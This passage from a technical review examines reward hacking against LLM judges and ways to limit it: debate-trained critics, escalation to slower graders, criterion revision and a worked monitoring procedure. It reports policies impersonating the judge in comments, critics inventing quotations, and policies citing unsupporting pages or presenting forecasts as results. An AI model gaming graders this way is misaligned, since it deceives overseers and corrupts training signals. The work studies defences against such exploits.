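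Some forms of refreshing cost much less than the figures in the table. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, continuing to train an existing judge often worked nearly as well as training a new one. At Liu and colleagues' speed, one pass through 1,000 new examples and 1,000 old ones would take about one GPU-hour instead of 160. Labels would then account for nearly all of the cost.

Revising the judge's instructions doesn't require training its weights. Kleinkop and colleagues tested 23 ways of doing this on 500 chatbot turns. The best method for one of their two judges used 18.7 million tokens, about 0.2% of what the high-effort judge would use in a full run. A larger version used 26.3 million without improving the result. These totals exclude the human scoring that guided the revisions.

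### An experiment with equal budgets

A break-even calculation estimates how much retraining or extra thinking time a developer could buy with the same budget, but it doesn't measure how much reward hacking either would prevent. To measure that, researchers would have to train policies with both approaches at equal cost. They could start five versions of the experiment from the same policy and grader.

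| Version | Thinking per verdict | Retraining during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Short | None |
| More thinking | Long | None |
| Refreshed | Short | On new answers from the current policy |
| Combined | As long as the remaining budget allows | On new answers from the current policy |
| Control | Short | On equally many new answers from the original policy |

The control gets its labels and is retrained at the same steps as the refreshed version. Comparing the two would separate the benefit of newer answers from the benefit of more labels. Wolf and colleagues' experiment could not fully separate these benefits.

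All versions except the baseline would get the same extra budget. The combined version would spend part of it on labels, leaving less for thinking than in the version that only thinks. It may do worse than either approach alone, since splitting a budget does not always combine the benefits. When Banerjee and colleagues divided \$13,000 between human and model labels, the average result almost never beat the better of the two sources used alone.

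The grader should be a model that can reason for longer or shorter without changing its weights, and it should learn to do both before the policy starts training. Otherwise thinking time and weights would change together, as they did in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Retraining a grader on short verdicts could also damage its ability to reason, so the combined version would need training examples that include reasoning, and producing them should count against its budget.

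Researchers should count the GPU time each version uses, including pauses and any repeated policy training, and convert it to dollars at a single price. They could run the experiment with model-generated labels and recalculate the costs at the price of human labels, provided they also check a sample against people's judgements. Each version should get the same number of tuning runs, since more tuning gives a method an unfair advantage.

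Which of two methods works better can change as spending rises. In Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness experiment, model labels produced most of their benefit within a few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human labels helped little at \$1,000, but at \$13,000 they overtook model labels in two of the three model families. Something similar could happen with retraining graders and giving them more time to think, so the experiment should cover at least a small, a medium and a large budget.

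The gold check must not be affected by how persuasive the policy's answers are. For mathematics, a program could compare the final number with a stored solution that neither the policy nor the grader can access. Researchers should also read a sample of the answers the program rejects. Because mathematics favours giving graders more time to think, a second task should use factual questions with a hidden answer key. For open-ended writing, people would have to compare answers without knowing which version produced them, and the sample should include the answers the grader rated highest.

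The researchers would regularly record the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and the share of the policy's answers that are correct. Both measures are needed because a grader that rejects nearly everything accepts few wrong answers but provides little training signal. The runs should last at least 1,200 steps, since the sharp rise in gold scores that accompanied fake refusals began only after step 700. Using eight seeds per version, as in most of Wolf and colleagues' settings, would help separate a real difference from variation between runs that differ only in their seed.

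Training the policies alone at Liu and colleagues' scale would take 5 × 8 × 3,840 = 153,600 GPU-hours for one task and one budget, or about \$421,000 at Amazon's price. Forty runs the size of Wolf and colleagues', including the gold scoring, would take 2,120 GPU-hours and cost about \$5,800. Their reward models are far too small to reason, so the experiment would need a larger grader and cost more. A policy of about one billion parameters with a four-billion-parameter judge would be a practical start.

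## Using both: trained critics, escalation and scheduled retraining

Developers can also combine learning and longer thinking in one run. One way is to keep the judge's weights fixed and train a critic alongside the policy. As the policy finds new ways to win the judge's approval, the critic learns new objections for the judge to weigh.

### Debate training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate training on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or training on another model's verdicts.) A solver writes a solution, a critic argues that it is wrong, and a judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. One model plays both solver and critic under different instructions, and learns from both roles. The judge gives eight separate verdicts. If a share $r$ of them favours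 the solver, the solver earns $r$ and the critic earns $1-r$, so six favourable verdicts give 0.75 and 0.25. In a summary with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only the solver's first answer once training is over, because the critic is there to make the reward more accurate.

The policy was a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was grading a stronger one for most of the run. Reference answers were used only for measurement, except in one comparison run that used them as the reward.

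Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\mathrm{MCC} = (t - f)\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{a\,(1-a)}},$$

where $t$ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, $f$ is its false-positive rate, $c$ is the share of all answers that are correct, and $a$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. It detects a judge that has started to accept nearly everything, which plain accuracy can hide. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 65 of those and 15 of the 30 wrong ones has an accuracy of 80% and an MCC of 0.49. If it later accepts 69 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones, its accuracy is still 72%, but its MCC has dropped to 0.20.

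| Reward used in training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Without a critic, the policy exploited the judge despite the eight verdicts. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. It learned to add comments impersonating the judge or the critic, which appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Even when a developer gives a judge room to think, the policy may learn to write answers that shorten the judge's reasoning.

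With the critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. The critic also raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points, which closes 45% of the gap to training on reference answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without reference answers can't tell when to stop training. The figures pool three runs without a critic and four with one, and there was only one run on reference answers.

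Debate training was slower because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and because only half of each batch trained the solver to write solutions.

### A weaker judge and a longer debate

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. This is close to the missing experiment on thinking time, because they trained a policy against the same judge model with much less reasoning and measured the results with an answer checker. Without a critic, the policy exploited the weakened judge sooner than the full-strength judge, which it had also exploited. Longer thinking therefore delayed exploitation but did not prevent it.

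A critic helped the weakened judge, and letting the solver reply helped more. The reply raised accuracy nearly to the level of debate with the full-strength judge. In preliminary tests, the reply did not help the full-strength judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* also found no benefit from rebuttals, but its debates involved no training and its critic could agree with the solver. Rebuttals may help only when a critic has learned to mislead the judge. With the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues' critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

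The critic gets its reward from the same judge and can exploit it too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake. One version of the critic's instructions told it to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely confirmed them, because it was rewarded only for winning.

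Other approaches did no better than the judge alone. Showing the judge two solutions at once sped up the exploitation, and critics that did not train with the solver were about as good as no critic, or worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by picking the best of several attempts and found that a critic's comments improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little.

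### Why another debate experiment went worse

In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained solvers and critics on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but exploitation of the judge got worse during training. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emphatic language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In the four-turn version, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution and then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

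Kenton and colleagues point out that the policy in Wells and colleagues' experiment could already solve most of the problems, which came from an easier set, and that its reasoning was restricted to 768 tokens. A policy with little left to learn about mathematics may gain more from persuasion. The word limits could matter at least as much, since Kenton and colleagues' own critic came to dominate the game when it had no word limit. The two teams also emphasise different results. The solver improved in both experiments, but the judge stayed reliable for most of the run only with Kenton and colleagues' critic.

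Kenton and colleagues think that, as models become more capable, debate is more likely to keep working than updating a reward model during training, because debate uses the policy's own ability to help the judge. A retrained grader, by contrast, can learn only what its labeller recognises. They did not test the two methods against each other, and none of their runs updated the judge.

In another of their experiments, they trained only the critic. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. A more capable critic may therefore find more mistakes without getting a weak judge to recognise them. Retraining the judge on debates might help, and Kenton and colleagues mention that Lang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a weak supervisor on material from stronger debaters.

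### Sending uncertain answers to a slower grader

Debate adds work to every verdict. It takes less work to combine a fast grader for most answers with a slow one for answers where the fast grader is likely to be wrong.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, paired an eight-billion-parameter reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The reward model compares two answers and also estimates how unfamiliar they are:

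$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}.$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers computed from the reward model's internal representation of the pair, $\lambda$ is a scaling factor, and $\Sigma$ is a matrix that gives low values in directions well covered by the training data. The score is close to 1 for familiar pairs and grows for unfamiliar ones. Pairs that score above a chosen threshold go to DeepSeek-R1. The score measures a lack of relevant training data, which a better judge can make up for. It does not measure how hard it is to choose between two similar answers, where a better judge would often be no surer.

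The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, a set of comparisons in which writing style often points to the wrong answer.

| Share of comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 clearly improved accuracy more than sending random pairs, although the uncertain pairs took it longer. On an easier benchmark, sending the most uncertain 24% of pairs took as long as sending a random 43%, and gave 90.6% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the random pairs.

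The gains in policy training were much smaller. On Arena-Hard, a policy trained with the reward model alone beat a fixed rival's answers in 28.1% of comparisons. This rose to 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18% of training pairs, compared with 28.5% when it judged a similar number of random pairs. The policy made only one pass through about 20,000 prompts, and language models graded the benchmarks. The experiment shows that escalating only the most uncertain pairs can improve a reward signal, but it was too short to test whether the signal resists sustained exploitation.

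Xu and colleagues also suggest, but did not try, training the reward model on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts. This would connect the two approaches, because each verdict would improve the current reward and also provide a label for the next retraining.

Uncertain verdicts are harder to identify when the judge is an LLM. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a weak, inexpensive judge needs to identify which cases to escalate for guidance, but that language models report their own uncertainty unreliably.

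### Confident mistakes and suspiciously high scores

If a fast grader escalates only the answers it is unsure about, its confident mistakes never reach the slow grader. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Jev-as-a-Reward* using Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. They sent an answer to a second judge only if Jev was less than 93% confident. On existing test data, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers but never confidently flagged a harmless one. Raising the threshold to 99% would have cut the confident misses from 11.2% of harmful answers to 1.9%, but sent 63% of all answers to the second judge.

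Lee and colleagues then trained policies against Jev to see whether they would move harmful content into this blind spot. When the reward was Jev's probability that the answer was harmless, harmful answers that Jev confidently passed became less common in all 11 runs, as judged by a reference model not used in training. In one run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. But in most runs they made up a larger share of the remaining harm, because the harm Jev could detect fell faster. When the researchers rounded Jev's probability to pass or fail, the rate of confidently passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. Developers should therefore track both this rate and its share of the remaining harm, and use the grader's probabilities without rounding them.

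A better second judge would still have missed most of the harmful answers that were confidently passed. People labelled ten of the confidently passed answers as harmful. GPT-4o-mini, the second judge, caught none of them, and two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught one. The sample is small and the cases were borderline, since the two human annotators never both called the same one harmful. Among the uncertain answers, GPT-4o-mini caught seven of the nine harmful ones but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones.

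Using a high score as a second trigger can catch some of the grader's confident mistakes. The highest-scoring answers receive the strongest reinforcement, so they are worth checking even when the grader's confidence is high. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) checks the highest-scoring answer to each prompt at every step. A 72-billion-parameter judge compares it with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the answer has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one, and any answer that violates an added criterion scores zero.

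In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the criterion required only that the output be "a script". The policy returned Python code. The reference answer made the mistake obvious, and the judge added a rule excluding programming scripts.

Over 300 steps, a policy trained with fixed criteria did best around step 100 and then declined. With two general rules against exploitation, the decline began around step 220. With the full method, which also adds quality criteria when it finds no exploit, the policy was still improving at the end. People agreed with 99% of the judge's decisions about exploitation when it had a reference answer and 67% when it did not. However, Gemini 3 Pro measured the improvement, so the policy could have learned habits that Gemini also overrates. Corrections also arrive late, because a new rule applies only when its prompt comes up again, about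 94 steps later.

### Graders that keep lessons between cases

*CARE* changes how a grader behaves without changing its weights. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having the judge write the lessons itself. The judge keeps a set of general instructions and uses them to write a grading guide for each new case. It criticises its own work after each verdict and revises the general instructions after every four cases.

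Doing this for every case used 10.9 times as much text as ordinary judging. A selective version, which first judges each pair of answers in both orders and learns only from pairs where the verdict changes, worked better and used only 3.9 times as much text as ordinary judging. With it, the share of pairs that GPT-4.1 judged correctly in both orders rose from 52.9% to 64.8% on one benchmark of questions about images and from 74.7% to 80.8% on another. Taking the majority of five ordinary verdicts used more text than the selective version and reached only 53.7% and 76.9%.

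The method uses no labels, so it can't detect a verdict that is wrong in both orders. Jwa and colleagues also tested it only on stored answers. In policy training, an answer that reliably exploits the judge would win in either order, so it would never trigger a lesson. The judge would also learn from its own verdicts, which let mistakes accumulate in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Lessons drawn from outside labels or reference answers would be safer.

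In *EvoRS*, a method by a different team also named Li and colleagues, a separate model proposes revisions to the scoring system and records which ones are accepted or rejected, but it never scores answers itself. The scoring rules stay fixed between revisions, so answers from the same stretch of training remain comparable.

### A procedure for one run

No experiment has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step rests on results from separate studies.

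1. **Audit the grader.** Measure exposure on problems that the policy usually fails, then find the smallest change that corrects each common mistake.
2. **Match the repair to the mistake.** Use more thinking for slips. If reading the answer misleads the grader, have it write its own first. Rewrite the criteria if they have a gap, and supply references or outside labels if the grader lacks knowledge. A trained critic is worth considering when the policy is stronger than the grader and can point to faults that the grader is able to check.
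3. **Choose the slow grader by testing it as a reward.** Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned were more accurate on stored stories at every size, yet judges that gave only an answer trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they had learned to judge, and the gold grader was itself an answer-only model, which may have favoured its own kind. Even so, a short trial run is better evidence than a test score.
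4. **Set the triggers before training.** Send the slow grader the uncertain answers, the highest-scoring ones and a small random sample. The random sample is the only one of the three that gives an unbiased estimate of how often the graders disagree.
5. **Keep a hidden check.** *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes one in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy's answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 steps. The warning sign is a growing gap between their scores. If one judge is always more generous by the same amount, the gap doesn't grow. Because of exploits like the fake refusals, people or an answer key should check some of the answers too.
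6. **Refresh on the slow grader's verdicts.** Have people check a sample first, mix in older labels, and compare the old and new graders on the same recent answers. Repeat the audit whenever a grader changes, including when a supplier releases a new version. Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 test answers with a new version of Jev for 14 cents.
7. **Stop or go back when the hidden check falls.** Restart the policy from a copy saved before the exploit spread.

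### The procedure in practice

Suppose a developer trains a policy to answer questions about companies' annual reports. The numbers are invented. Each step produces 256 answers, eight for each of 32 questions. The fast grader gives its verdict in one token. The slow grader is the same model with 2,000 tokens to find the relevant passage and write its own answer before it sees the policy's. Accountants have answered 400 other questions, which are too few for training but enough for a hidden check.

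The audit finds three common faults.

| Fault | Share of answers | Fast grader accepts | Slow grader accepts | Exposure, fast grader | Exposure, slow grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure from the wrong year | 4% | 40% | 5% | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| No warning that a figure is provisional | 5% | 90% | 90% | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Misunderstood accounting term | 3% | 45% | 40% | 3.5 | 3.1 |

Longer thinking deals only with the first fault. The second fault has the highest exposure, but neither grader penalises it because no criterion mentions provisional figures. The developer therefore adds a criterion that does. For the third fault, the developer pays accountants for 300 labels and retrains the model that both graders use.

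During training, the slow grader receives the 38 most uncertain answers at each step, the highest-scoring answer to each of the 32 questions, and five random ones. If none of these overlap, it grades 75 answers and uses at most 150,000 tokens per step, compared with 512,000 if it graded every answer.

The developer runs the hidden check every 50 steps and follows two rules. The developer refreshes the fast grader if its rate of accepting wrong answers is at least ten percentage points above its starting level, and stops training if accuracy is at least three points below its best. Each rule applies only when the result holds at two checks in a row, because with 400 questions, chance alone can move an accuracy figure by two or three points.

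| Training | Step | Policy's accuracy | Wrong answers the fast grader accepts | Wrong answers the slow grader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stretch | 0 | 55% | 20% | 8% |
| First stretch | 100 | 62% | 23% | 8% |
| First stretch | 150 | 64% | 36% | 10% |
| First stretch | 200 | 61% | 52% | 11% |
| After the refresh | 100 | 62% | 10% | 8% |
| After the refresh | 300 | 71% | 14% | 13% |
| After the refresh | 350 | 68% | 27% | 25% |
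| After the refresh | 400 | 66% | 41% | 40% |

By step 200, the fast grader has triggered the first rule. The policy has learned to cite real pages that don't support the figures in its answers. The fast grader accepts these citations with confidence, so most never reach the slow grader, which looks up the cited page and usually rejects the ones it checks. Checking the best answer to each question isn't enough, because other answers in the same group also contain these citations.

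The slow grader has now given 15,000 verdicts. The developer sets aside 200 for accountants to check, and they agree with 188. The developer retrains the fast grader on 3,000 of the other verdicts together with the older labels, and leaves the slow grader as it is. Of the 200 checked answers, 80 are wrong and 120 are correct. The old fast grader accepted 42 of the wrong answers and 114 of the correct ones, while the new one accepts 8 and 113. The developer switches to the new grader and restarts the policy's training from the copy saved at step 100.

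The second stretch goes well until step 300. Accuracy then falls at two checks in a row, which triggers the second rule. This time, the slow grader accepts nearly as many wrong answers as the fast one, so retraining the fast grader on the slow grader's verdicts would teach it to keep accepting them. The developer goes back to the copy from step 300 and asks the accountants to read the highest-scoring answers from step 400. They find that the policy has been presenting forecasts as actual results. A third stretch would need a new criterion or more of the accountants' labels. If neither is worthwhile, the developer keeps the policy from step 300, which has an accuracy of 71%.
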